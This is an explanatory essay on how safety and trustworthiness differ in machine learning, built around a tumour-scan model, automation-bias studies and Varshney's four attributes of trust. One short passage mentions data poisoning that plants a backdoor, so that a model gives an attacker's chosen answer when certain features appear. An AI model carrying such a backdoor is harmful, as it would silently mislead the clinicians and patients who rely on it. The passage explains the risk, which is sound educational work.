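# Safety and trustworthiness in machine learning: how they differ and how they combine

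## Trust, trustworthiness, safety and assurance

A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Lenders use machine learning to score applicants, employers to screen résumés and hospitals to look for disease in images. Regulators and customers commonly ask that such systems be both safe and trustworthy. The two words mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A system is safe, roughly, when it seldom causes serious harm. To be trustworthy, it must also be something that people can understand and use well, and its purpose must agree with theirs. Assurance is the work of showing with evidence that a system has one of these properties.

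### A model that reads scans

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates from a medical scan how likely a patient is to have a tumour. A radiologist looks at the same scan, sees the estimate, knows something of the patient's history, and makes the final decision. Health services are trying out tools roughly like this. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the news that EDITH, a British trial of AI-assisted breast screening, will begin recruiting patients, but warned that the tool will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

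Four questions about this arrangement are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model is accurate, which someone can check by counting how often its answers agree with doctors' established diagnoses. The second is whether it is safe, which also depends on how much harm each error does and to whom. A false alarm may lead to a second appointment and a missed tumour to a death, yet a plain count of errors gives them equal weight. A model could be right on almost every scan and still fail on one rare, fast-growing cancer, or on every image from a make of scanner absent from its training data.

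Testing a machine learning tool alone cannot show whether a radiologist trusts it, because trust is the radiologist's attitude towards the tool. Whether the tool deserves that trust depends on the system itself, regardless of how the radiologist currently feels about it.

A model can be accurate and still not deserve trust. Kush Varshney of IBM Research, writing in the computing magazine XRDS (2019), mentions models for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays that gave weight to text in the image instead of the patient's anatomy. Such a model can score well where the text correlates with the disease, but that score could be worthless at a hospital that marks its films differently.

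### How the model learns

That kind of failure comes from the way developers build these models. The usual method is supervised learning. The developer collects past cases, each with *features*, the input data (for a scan, the brightness of every pixel), and a *label*, the correct answer (tumour or no tumour). An algorithm then searches a family of mathematical functions for one, written $h$, that turns features $x$ into a prediction $h(x)$ close to the true label $y$. The *loss*, $L$, measures how far each prediction is from the true label; where the label is a quantity, the squared difference $(h(x)-y)^2$ is a common choice. With $m$ training cases, the algorithm looks for the $h$ with the smallest average loss, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$. The training cases stand in for future patients, whose labels are not yet known, and they can do so only if the new scans come from the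 same probability distribution as the old ones. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and Varshney, in XRDS, describes it as the biggest problem in putting machine-learning systems to use.

Training a model to minimise its average loss does not directly account for harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that the loss is an abstract distance between predicted and true values, which need not correspond to loss of life or health. They also point out that the case for minimising it rests on averages over large numbers. A good average does not guarantee a good result for an individual patient, and a very rare kind of tumour barely changes the average, however badly the model does on it. They therefore define safety separately, as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about harms whose probabilities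 are unknown.

### What it is to trust a machine

Many writers on trust in machines start from a definition developed for people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is central to this definition. If a radiologist studies every scan with full care before looking at a model's estimate, and never changes a decision because of it, the radiologist is not relying on the model and the question of trust does not arise. It arises when the radiologist is willing to skip a second look because the model found nothing, and so could miss a tumour if the model is wrong.

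Mayer and colleagues treat trust as the willingness to take a risk and separate it from actually taking the risk, because people can act as though they trust for other reasons. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager is sure to punish any betrayal. Similarly, a radiologist with too many patients may skip their own look and rely on the model only because they lack time.

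Trust also differs from finding someone predictable. A superior who always punishes people for bringing bad news is perfectly predictable, which is why nobody will risk bringing it. Prediction is still important to the account of trust that Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One errs at random. The other errs in a pattern, and an explanation of how it works shows the user which inputs it is more likely to get right. Only the patterned model gives its user something to depend on. On their account, trust in a model's correctness depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether the user can tell its good answers from its bad ones. This is consistent with the example of the superior, because knowing which tumours a scan reader misses may make a radiologist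 willing to depend on it for other tumours, but not for those.

Mayer and colleagues wrote their 1995 definition of trust for workplaces, and it fits software awkwardly because it assumes that the truster sees the other party as acting "with volition". Software that reads scans has no obvious volition. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues respond by limiting their account to systems that users credit with intent, and suggest "reliance" as the word for other automation. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) uses the 1995 wording unchanged. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) instead uses a definition that Lee and See wrote with automation in mind, in which trust is an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. All of these accounts include exposure to loss, which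 is enough for the radiologist's case, because a radiologist can risk a diagnosis on software without believing that it has intentions.

### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define it relative to a "contract", a stated requirement for what the system should do, and call a model trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. A model that reads scans might be trustworthy for finding tumours on one hospital's machines and for nothing else. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. They call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it came from something else, perhaps a well-designed interface. They accept the odd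 consequence that a user who trusts a perfectly good model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model never fails that user.

An experiment on breast radiologists comes close to this test. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied how radiologists respond to bad advice that seems to come from a machine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each with a suggested rating that they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. The radiologists kept following much of the advice after it became unreliable. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced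 radiologists the drop was smaller but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Because the product was imaginary and the experimenters chose its error rate, those figures cannot describe any real hospital. A later study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial tool. Ten readers from Britain's national breast-screening programme, with a median of fourteen years' experience, read sixty cases alone and then again with the tool six weeks later. On the cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 report on a radiology news site. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at those images slightly less. The problem therefore persisted with experienced readers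 and a real product. The tool erred on nearly half the test cases, so the study is evidence of how readers respond to its errors, but it provides very little evidence of how often such errors reach patients.

The opposite failure, in which a system gets less trust than it deserves, is harder to demonstrate, because one must first show that the system deserves more. The nearest case is an experiment on chest X-rays by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* compared the answers of 227 professional radiologists with the pooled judgement of five senior specialists. By that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the model's, but gave its predictions too little weight relative to their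 own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both drew on the same image, so too little trust explains only part of the result. Deserving trust also takes more than accuracy, and this model had no access to the patients' clinical histories, which did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

All three experiments recorded what people did, and their trust is inferred from that. The National Academies treat trust as one of several influences on whether someone relies on automation, alongside workload and confidence in one's own skill. A reader who accepts a wrong suggestion may be tired or unsure of the case. Still, a mismatch between people's reliance on a system and its trustworthiness matters whatever the cause. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, drawing on older research on automation, write that trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants leads to misuse,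 and trusting it less leads to disuse. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) offers the practical rule that users should neither distrust a trustworthy system nor trust an untrustworthy one. In the reading room, this amounts to appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong.

### Assurance

Unlike the radiologist who works with the scan reader, the hospital that buys it must decide whether to allow it at all, usually before anyone there has used it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses compares this situation to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Tate counts a system as assured when the authorities who regulate its use have enough justified confidence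 in its trustworthiness to permit that use in stated settings. More generally, assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system has a stated property. An assurance case is the structured argument that links the evidence to the claim, and a safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is safe.

The word "justified" distinguishes assurance from persuasion. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may well have raised passengers' trust, but it was irrelevant to the regulators. A hospital could similarly win over its radiologists by telling them which famous clinic already uses a tool, but the hospital would be no closer to knowing whether the tool is trustworthy.

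The evidence has to cover everything trustworthiness includes, which is more than avoiding harm. A scan reader that returned every image without an answer would cause no harm of its own, but it would be useless. Tate asks that a system dependably do its job well, that it dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. To show why correct use matters, Tate cites AI systems for medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but, in clinical practice, raised costs without raising detection rates and in some cases left patients worse off. Varshney makes a similar division for machine learning in the lecture *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022). He sorts the attributes of trustworthy AI into safety and what he calls teaming, which concerns working with people and serving their ends.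 If he is right, a hospital could have a flawless safety case for its scan reader and still not know whether its radiologists ought to depend on it.

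## Four attributes of trustworthiness and the line between safety and teaming

Varshney (2020), in *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning*, breaks trust down into four parts, two in each half: basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose. For a model that reads scans, basic accuracy means being right about scans like those in its training data. Reliability means staying right when something changes, such as the scanner, the patients or the honesty of whoever supplied the data. Human interaction covers communication between the model and the radiologist. Aligned purpose concerns what the hospital and the vendor use the model for, and whom that benefits. These four are better described as attributes of trustworthiness than as dimensions of trust, which is Varshney's term.

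Varshney (2021), in the lecture slides *Trustworthy AI*, illustrates the attributes by asking whether the audience trusts the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge to run fast. Varshney's evidence of competence is that Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in under two hours on 12 October 2019. His evidence of reliability is that Kipchoge won thirteen of the fifteen marathons listed since 2013. Varshney also describes Kipchoge as open and selfless. These attributes seem irrelevant to whether he will run fast, but they would matter to a training partner, who depends on him for more than speed. Which attributes count therefore depends on what one is trusting someone to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues similarly hold that a model is trustworthy only relative to a stated contract.

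### From trustworthy people to trustworthy machines

The runner is a natural example because Varshney took the attributes from writing about people. *Trust in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2021) presents accuracy, reliability, openness and selflessness as principles that people and machines share. These are closest to the management scholar Aneil Mishra's description of trustworthy people as competent, reliable, open and concerned, meaning that they care about the other party's interests.

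Another model comes from advice to consultants and lawyers. The Law Gazette traces it to *The Trusted Advisor*, a book of 2000 by David Maister, Charles Green and Robert Galford, who wrote trustworthiness as an equation:

$$T = \frac{C + R + I}{S}$$

$C$ stands for credibility, meaning an adviser's words and credentials. In *The Trust Equation*, Green (2008) describes $R$, reliability, as how consistent clients find the adviser's actions, both with one another and with the adviser's words. $I$ is intimacy, or how safe a client feels sharing things, and $S$ is self-orientation, which is partly selfishness. Halving $S$ doubles the result, so an adviser's motives affect how much the other three terms count. Because those three are added together, an adviser can make up for poor reliability with excellent credentials. Varshney borrows the four terms but leaves out the arithmetic, which seems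 wise, because a model's high accuracy on an old scanner does not make up for the tumours it misses in patients scanned on a new one.

In a book on how companies win and lose trust, Sucher and Gupta name competence, motives, means and impact as the four attributes of trustworthiness. A trusted company makes products that work, has good intentions, treats people fairly and takes responsibility for its effects, including unintended ones.

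Two of Varshney's sources are about AI. In 2020, Ehsan Toreini and colleagues listed ability, integrity, benevolence and predictability. The first three are the factors of trustworthiness that Mayer and colleagues proposed for the workplace in 1995. Toreini and colleagues added predictability, which is slightly awkward because Mayer and colleagues had carefully distinguished trusting people from finding them predictable.

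The other source, Ashoori and Weisz's *In AI We Trust?* (2019), is an experiment in which 320 people on a crowdsourcing site read about decisions involving an AI model. Each person rated one scenario about a prison sentence and one about a meal plan. The descriptions varied in six other ways, such as whether a person or the AI made the final decision. Trust ratings were higher when people could examine how the model reached its recommendation, and when information about its training and testing was available.

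Varshney arranges these lists in a table and adds a row for the technical problems of machine learning. The version below follows the one in the 2022 lecture, with the four attributes as column headings.

| Source | Basic accuracy | Reliability | Human interaction | Aligned purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra (people) | competent | reliable | open | concerned |
| Maister and colleagues (people) | credibility | reliability | intimacy | low self-orientation |
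| Sucher and Gupta (companies) | competent | uses fair means | answers for its effects | wants to serve other people, not only itself |
| Toreini and colleagues (AI) | ability | integrity | predictability | benevolence |
| Ashoori and Weisz (AI) | technical competence | reliability | understandability | personal attachment |
| Varshney (machine learning) | accuracy | robustness to distribution shift, fairness, robustness to attack | explainability, communicating uncertainty, transparency, value alignment | social good, empowering people |
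| Half of trustworthiness | safety | safety | teaming | teaming |

Some of the entries fit their columns loosely. Taking responsibility for one's impact is not much like being open, and integrity includes much more than reliability. "Personal attachment" sounds like a bond with a benevolent partner, but Ashoori and Weisz measured it with statements such as "I like this decision-making process", and a person can like a process that serves someone else's interests. They also had to drop their understandability scale because answers to its two statements, which were meant to measure the same thing, were barely correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.11, while the scales they kept all exceeded 0.70).

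The meaning of "reliability" also changes down the column. For Ashoori and Weisz, a reliable process would make the same recommendation again under the same conditions. Varshney is mostly interested in what happens when the conditions change. A scan reader that gave the same wrong answer for every image from a new scanner would be reliable in the first sense but not the second.

So the table organises the subject well, but it is weak evidence that trustworthiness has exactly these four parts. Research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman gives somewhat better evidence for the line between safety and teaming. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) reports that they studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust and found that the words fall into four groups: capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. They call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust.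 Performance trust closely matches Varshney's safety half. Moral trust matches the teaming half much less closely, because a colleague can be sincere and still impossible to understand.

### Why accuracy and reliability make up safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it. Risk is an average over outcomes whose probabilities are known. It corresponds to a model's basic accuracy on data from a known distribution, though imperfectly, because accuracy counts errors without weighing their costs as risk does. Reliability corresponds to epistemic uncertainty because it concerns how well the model performs when its developers had the wrong probabilities.

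In the 2020 paper, Varshney addresses the problems of reliability with mismatched hypothesis testing, a theory from signal processing about choosing between two hypotheses with a rule that assumes the wrong distributions. Suppose a model reduces each scan to a single number $x$, which follows a bell curve around 0 in healthy patients and around 2 in patients with tumours, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally common, the best rule is to report a tumour whenever $x$ is above 1. This rule is wrong about 15.9% of the time in each group.

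Now the hospital buys a new scanner that adds 1 to every reading. Readings centre on 1 for healthy patients and on 3 for patients with tumours, but the model still uses its old threshold. It raises a false alarm for half of the healthy patients and misses 2.3% of the tumours, for an overall error rate of 26.1%. The two groups are no harder to tell apart than before, so all the additional errors come from the mismatch between the old threshold and the new readings. Moving the threshold to 2 would bring the error rate back to 15.9%. In general, the rule compares the ratio $q_1(x)/q_0(x)$ with a threshold, where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the distributions in the training data. The patients' readings, however, come from different distributions, $p_0$ and $p_1$.

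Distribution shift occurs when the world changes so that the training data no longer matches it. In a data poisoning attack, someone creates a mismatch deliberately by slipping false examples into the training data. XRDS describes a variant in which the false examples create a backdoor, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever certain features appear. More surprisingly, Varshney also counts algorithmic fairness as a case of mismatch.

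### What falls under teaming

One can measure accuracy and reliability on stored scans without involving any users, but interaction and purpose depend on particular people. An explanation that helps a senior radiologist may be useless to a trainee, and a system's purpose can only be aligned with the purposes of particular people. This is probably the best reason for grouping interaction and purpose under one name, although Varshney does not state it explicitly. The lecture treats interaction as mainly a communication problem. The person who receives a prediction has to combine it with their own observations and biases. Interaction includes explanations, statements of the model's uncertainty, and transparency about how its developers built and tested it.

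*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) objects that principles of this sort, including Varshney's, are "inherently techno-centric". They describe the technology, whereas trust is a judgement that a person makes. This is a fair description of the lists, since "explainability" in the table is a property of a model, and a model can have it before anyone has checked that a radiologist understands the explanation. The objection is less damaging to the decomposition, which is about whether a system deserves trust. It does mean that a developer cannot satisfy the interaction attribute just by adding an explanation feature.

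Purpose is what a system is for. XRDS calls intended use the final element of trust and compares it with kindness and benevolence in people. Its examples are machine-learning projects that reduce hunger or ill health. Varshney's 2022 book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds the condition that systems should help people flourish "in ways they consent to". A health service that used scans to steer patients towards treatment they had refused might mean well and still fail this condition.

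It is also unclear whose idea of a good purpose should count. In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, including Varshney (2023), warn that turning principles into objective indicators for auditors risks "formalizing a distinctly privileged perspective" on trustworthiness. Accuracy has a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide which diagnoses count as correct. But specialists can often settle a diagnosis with a biopsy, while there is no comparable test for whether a purpose is good.

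### Cases that fall on both sides

Fairness is a good test of the line between safety and teaming. Suppose an employer trains a model on past hiring decisions, and the managers who made them marked women down. Mathematically, this is the scanner example again, with $q$ as the distribution in the records and $p$ as the one the employer would like the model to have learned from. With a new scanner, $p$ is a fact about the hospital that anyone can discover by collecting more images, whereas more hiring records from the same managers would only reproduce the bias. XRDS says the training data should capture "what could be" instead of what is, so someone has to specify what $p$ should be.

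XRDS describes unfairness both as a mismatch in the data, which groups fairness with reliability, and as behaviour out of line with society's values, which groups it with purpose. It recommends diverse development teams because models take on the values of their creators. Both descriptions seem right. Matching a desired distribution is the same kind of technical problem as distribution shift, but people must first choose that distribution, which means deciding whose interests the system should serve.

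In *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney gives another reason for counting fairness as safety. Engineers build reserves into their designs, such as a boiler wall thicker than it needs to be. Varshney suggests that a fairness requirement works like such a reserve, because it keeps the ratio between two groups' outcomes close to one. If a model shortlists 30% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.5 and the model fails the requirement. The comparison is a bit strained, since a thick wall guards against unforeseen pressures, while the disparity between groups is something anyone can measure. Still, losing a job or going to prison because of a biased score is surely serious enough to count as the kind of harm that safety is meant to prevent.

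Value alignment, which means getting a system to act on people's values, bears on safety, although Varshney's table lists it under interaction, next to explanations. The table probably groups them because both are forms of communication. An explanation gives a person information from the machine, while value alignment gives the machine information about what people care about. But in the Carnegie talk, Varshney says those values get into a model through the loss function. A typical loss function gives every misfiled email the same penalty, even if one is an urgent request from the recipient's boss. Setting better penalties requires eliciting people's values, and Varshney calls value alignment the crux of safety for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

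This makes the safety half depend on the teaming half. An outcome is a harm only if it is bad enough to pass a threshold, and how bad it is depends on people's judgments. If the developers of a system that reads medical scans misunderstand how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm, their estimate of risk will be wrong even if they know the probabilities exactly.

The line between safety and teaming is hardest to draw when a system has a bad purpose. Wood imagines a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without considering whether civilians are nearby. Under Varshney's definition, this system is unsafe, because society measures the harm and would count the civilian deaths. Its failure is therefore not only one of purpose, even though it is accurate and reliable at the wrong task of simply hitting vehicles. Wood adds that a rival system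 that strikes less reliably could be more ethical if it holds back because its designers wanted to spare civilians.

But a bad purpose need not be a safety problem. A streaming service might recommend the films that earn it the most money while telling viewers that it chose the ones they will like best. Its purpose conflicts with theirs, but a dull evening is too minor to count as harm. A system with a good purpose can also be unsafe. A charity could build a diagnostic tool to help patients but train it on people who are very different from the ones it serves.

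The techniques overlap as well. In the 2022 lecture, Varshney lists interpretable models, measures of uncertainty and transparency as ways of achieving safety, although the table puts explainability, uncertainty and transparency under interaction. These classifications are compatible because a technique can serve both purposes. A developer can read an interpretable model to check whether it has learned a quirk of the data, and a radiologist can read the same model to decide whether to follow it. A measure of uncertainty can trigger a handover to a dermatologist or appear on the dermatologist's screen. Varshney seems to have noticed the ambiguity, because the 2021 slides list "uncertainty quantification" under interaction and the lecture changes it to "uncertainty communication".

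Safety and teaming are therefore distinct but can overlap. Either can fail while the other holds, so each is worth assessing separately. A single defect can also be a failure of both, so a hospital that assigns safety to its engineers and purpose to an ethics committee cannot treat the two as unrelated.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, so they would reject half of the table, or at least its heading. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use them as a clock. Baier remarks that if Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. He could have betrayed them only if they had trusted him, which would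 have meant depending on his goodwill towards them.

Mark Ryan applied this kind of distinction to AI in 2020. On some accounts, trust depends on the other party's motives, and an AI system has no feelings towards anyone. On others, it depends on what the other party ought to do, and nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible. AI systems do satisfy a third account, on which trusting something means rationally predicting how it will perform, but Ryan considers that a form of reliance. Ryan also worries that calling a system trustworthy makes it sound like a person and may draw responsibility away from the companies and people who develop and use it.

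One reply is to define trust by its function. The radiologist who skips a second look has accepted a risk, and that is what matters to patients, whether or not the software has goodwill. Singh and Mayer take this approach, applying the 1995 workplace account to AI with a scorecard of critical questions for judging a system. (They also use "trustworthiness" differently, to mean the truster's evaluation of the other party, so it depends partly on who is judging.) The functional reply is good enough for most research on people and machines, because researchers can observe in experiments whether someone depends on a suggestion but can hardly observe betrayal. There is therefore a useful sense of "trust" that doesn't involve goodwill, though Baier may still be right about people.

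The other reply is to accept Baier's distinction and place the trust in the people behind the system. Suppose a vendor knows that its scan reader fails on one make of scanner and says nothing. A radiologist who finds out has good reason to feel betrayed by the vendor. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, places trust mainly in institutions. Shneiderman attributes reliable systems to technical practices, safe organisations to good management, and trust to independent oversight by regulators, professional bodies, auditors and the insurers who pay when something fails.

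This second reply seems to capture what people mean when they are angry about a bad system, but it is an incomplete guide to whether to depend on a system. Honest and careful developers can still produce a model that has learned something none of them intended, so a radiologist could rightly trust everyone involved and still be wrong to rely on the scan reader.

The four attributes survive the objection with one correction, which concerns aligned purpose. People want accuracy and reliability even from things they merely rely on, and a tool can be easy or hard to understand without having motives. A model has no benevolence, but Varshney's examples of aligned purpose are mostly about people. In XRDS, intended use is an item on a fact sheet that the supplier fills in. Manning's *Establishing trust*, the opening chapter of an early version of Varshney's book, includes a statement about the author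 himself, under headings for competence, reliability, interaction, and motivation and values. It makes more sense to treat aligned purpose as a property of a system in the hands of particular people. As Wood points out, the same drone may be trustworthy to an army fighting another army and deeply untrustworthy to peacekeepers.

### Tools, teammates and working animals

Varshney's term for the other half, "teaming", is open to a similar complaint. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." In his view, they are there to reduce people's workload and raise their performance, and people remain responsible for the result. He observes that people who use lifts and cameras appreciate the automation but think of themselves as operating the device.

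Shneiderman's argument rests on treating automation and human control as two separate dimensions. An influential scale from 1978 ranks automation in ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman thinks this is a mistake. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than bare hands would. Some devices, such as airbags, must act without waiting for anybody. For complicated tasks that people do not understand well, Shneiderman wants both high automation and high control, and thinks designers will achieve this sooner if they stop picturing the computer as a partner.

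Johnson and colleagues (2014), whom Shneiderman criticises on this point, are closer to his position than the quarrel suggests. They argue that designers should plan for people and machines that depend on each other in a shared task. Each must be able to observe, predict and direct what the other does. A person could want all of that from a tool. Shneiderman's own example of excessive automation, the flight-control software called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, fails by both standards. The manual did not describe it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. Critics of "teammates" can call this a loss of control and advocates can call it a failure of interaction, but both would ask Boeing for the same changes.

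The dispute over Varshney's "teaming" may be about more than terminology, because the word may affect how people behave. One can use it as a label for interaction and purpose without believing that software joins teams. But researchers who design machine teammates hope that a system that adapts to its user will create common ground, and they acknowledge that users may credit it with more ability than it has.

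Wood disagrees with Shneiderman, using an analogy to animals. Armies have long trusted dogs in war, even though dogs are opaque and can act against a handler's wishes. Wood argues that people who use autonomous and opaque AI systems in medicine or war should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. In Wood's view, a person who thinks of a system as a hammer will not watch for unexpected behavior.

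Under the proposal, a handler joins the system during its training, learns what data went into it, watches it make mistakes and tries to trick it. In deployment, the handler decides whether conditions are right to "take off the leash", and answers for the outcome as a dog handler answers for a bite. Afterwards, the handler helps the technicians find out what went wrong. The handler becomes familiar with the system through this work, and Wood considers familiarity more important than transparency. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, and experienced pilots can sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before they can say what.

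Wood acknowledges limits to the analogy. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas a fault in networked software can appear on many weapons at once and has different causes, such as corrupted data or electronic interference. Handlers can also grow too attached to their robots. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger, so this is a serious failure of teaming, which the handler model might encourage. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the hardware it runs on as replaceable.

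Wood also denies that present AI systems are agents, because they execute processes and cannot be sincere in the way a dog can. Wood still wants handlers to *view* them as collaborators, expecting that this attitude will make handlers take more care. So Wood and Shneiderman largely agree about what the machine is and who is responsible for it, but they disagree about whether people are more careful when they think of it as a tool or as a partner. That is an empirical question. Wood offers analogies and anecdotes, and Shneiderman offers mostly accidents and design examples, but neither compares people who hold the two views.

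Familiarity may not be enough in a hospital. It would help most with errors that a radiologist sees often enough to learn their pattern. A radiologist who had worked with a scan reader for years might still never have seen it process a scan of a certain rare cancer, and so would not know how it fails on one. Unlike a dog, the model can also change overnight when the vendor updates it. Wood's emphasis on training is more useful here. Wood argues that nobody can simply buy an AI system and expect to use it responsibly, just as nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. Hospitals generally buy their scan readers already trained, so radiologists would need some substitute for being present during the training, such as a supervised period of trying to make the model fail on the hospital's own scans.

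## Safety as reducing the risk and uncertainty of harm

A hospital that tries to make a scan reader fail has to know which failures count. Engineers usually define safety separately for each product. For example, a safe toy has no lead paint, and a safe road does not curve too sharply. Such rules do not apply to a model that reads scans or scores borrowers. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) therefore borrowed a general definition from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who had looked for what safety has in common across many branches of engineering. Varshney and Alemzadeh then developed it in more detail.

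### From outcomes to safety

In this definition, a system receives an input and produces an outcome, which people may or may not want. Every outcome has a cost that society can measure, at least roughly, such as a level of illness. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. The cost of a missed tumour is far above any sensible threshold. A false alarm is harder to classify, because it may lead to only one more appointment or to a month of dread and a needless biopsy.

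Risk applies when the probability of each outcome is known but the outcome itself is not. It is the expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients a model misses 2 tumours and raises 80 false alarms, and that a missed tumour has a cost of 100 units and a false alarm a cost of 1. The risk is $(2 \times 100 + 80 \times 1)/1000 = 0.28$ units per patient. In the 2016 paper, Varshney counts only costs severe enough to be harms, so if false alarms fall below that threshold, the risk is 0.20. The later paper defines risk simply as expected cost. Under the narrower definition, a model could raise five times as many false alarms without becoming less safe. Ignoring small costs seems right for bad film recommendations but doubtful for screening, where they fall on many healthy people.

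Epistemic uncertainty applies when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Someone could in principle find the missing information, although gathering it may be too hard in practice. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even when the odds are known, as with a fair die. Manning's *Safety*, a chapter of Varshney's book, pairs aleatoric uncertainty with probability and epistemic uncertainty with possibility. For example, a hospital may not know how likely a new scanner is to cause its model to make errors, but it can see that this is possible.

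Safety is then "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". A developer has to reduce both risk and uncertainty when the possible outcomes are severe enough to count as harm, but only risk matters below that threshold, so a streaming service can look for the lowest average loss. The definition doesn't set a level at which a system becomes safe, which Varshney and Alemzadeh leave to society. They note that the public's tolerance varies widely, from hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads to only tens in commercial aircraft.

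### Why a low average loss is not enough

In machine learning, the risk of a model $h$ is its expected loss, $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$, where the features $X$ and labels $Y$ have joint probability density $f$. Developers do not know $f$, so they minimise the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss over the training cases. This works because the empirical risk converges to the true risk for every candidate $h$ at once as the number of training cases grows. With too few cases, a complicated function can fit the training data almost perfectly and do badly on new data, so developers also limit how complicated $h$ may be. Varshney and Alemzadeh credit this method with automatically reducing the probability of harm, which does not always happen in other fields, but they object that it deals with only part of safety.

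The convergence depends on the training cases coming from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project at IBM to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of the best predictors were contract terms that required people to stay for a fixed time after IBM had bought their company. Those terms did predict who stayed, but only in the old records. Techniques for adapting a model to a new distribution require some knowledge of that distribution, which is sometimes unavailable.

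Even data from the right distribution can leave large regions of the input space empty. The IBM records included an Australian employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion, but no one similar. A model still makes a prediction for such a person, but its *inductive bias* (the kind of function the developer allowed it to learn) determines the answer. A straight line and a curve could fit all the other employees equally well and give very different predictions for this one.

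A model's average error rate is also a poor guide to its results on a small number of cases. If a model errs on exactly 10% of patients in the long run and a rural clinic uses it on 20, there is about a 4% chance that it gets five or more of them wrong, an error rate of at least 25%. On 2,000 patients, the chance of a rate that high is practically zero. Varshney writes that if a model will be used on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average. He lists this as a form of uncertainty, which is a little odd under his own definition, since the clinic could know every probability exactly and still be unlucky. It is better seen as a reason why an expected value can be the wrong summary of a known risk.

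The last gap is that the usual loss, $L(h(x), y)$, doesn't measure harm to people. A loss that did would have the form $L(x, h(x), y)$, because the same error can be trivial for one person and disastrous for another. Its designer would also have to decide whose harm to count. Someone applying for a loan wants approval whether or not they can repay, while the lender wants to approve only those who will, which happens to match the standard loss.

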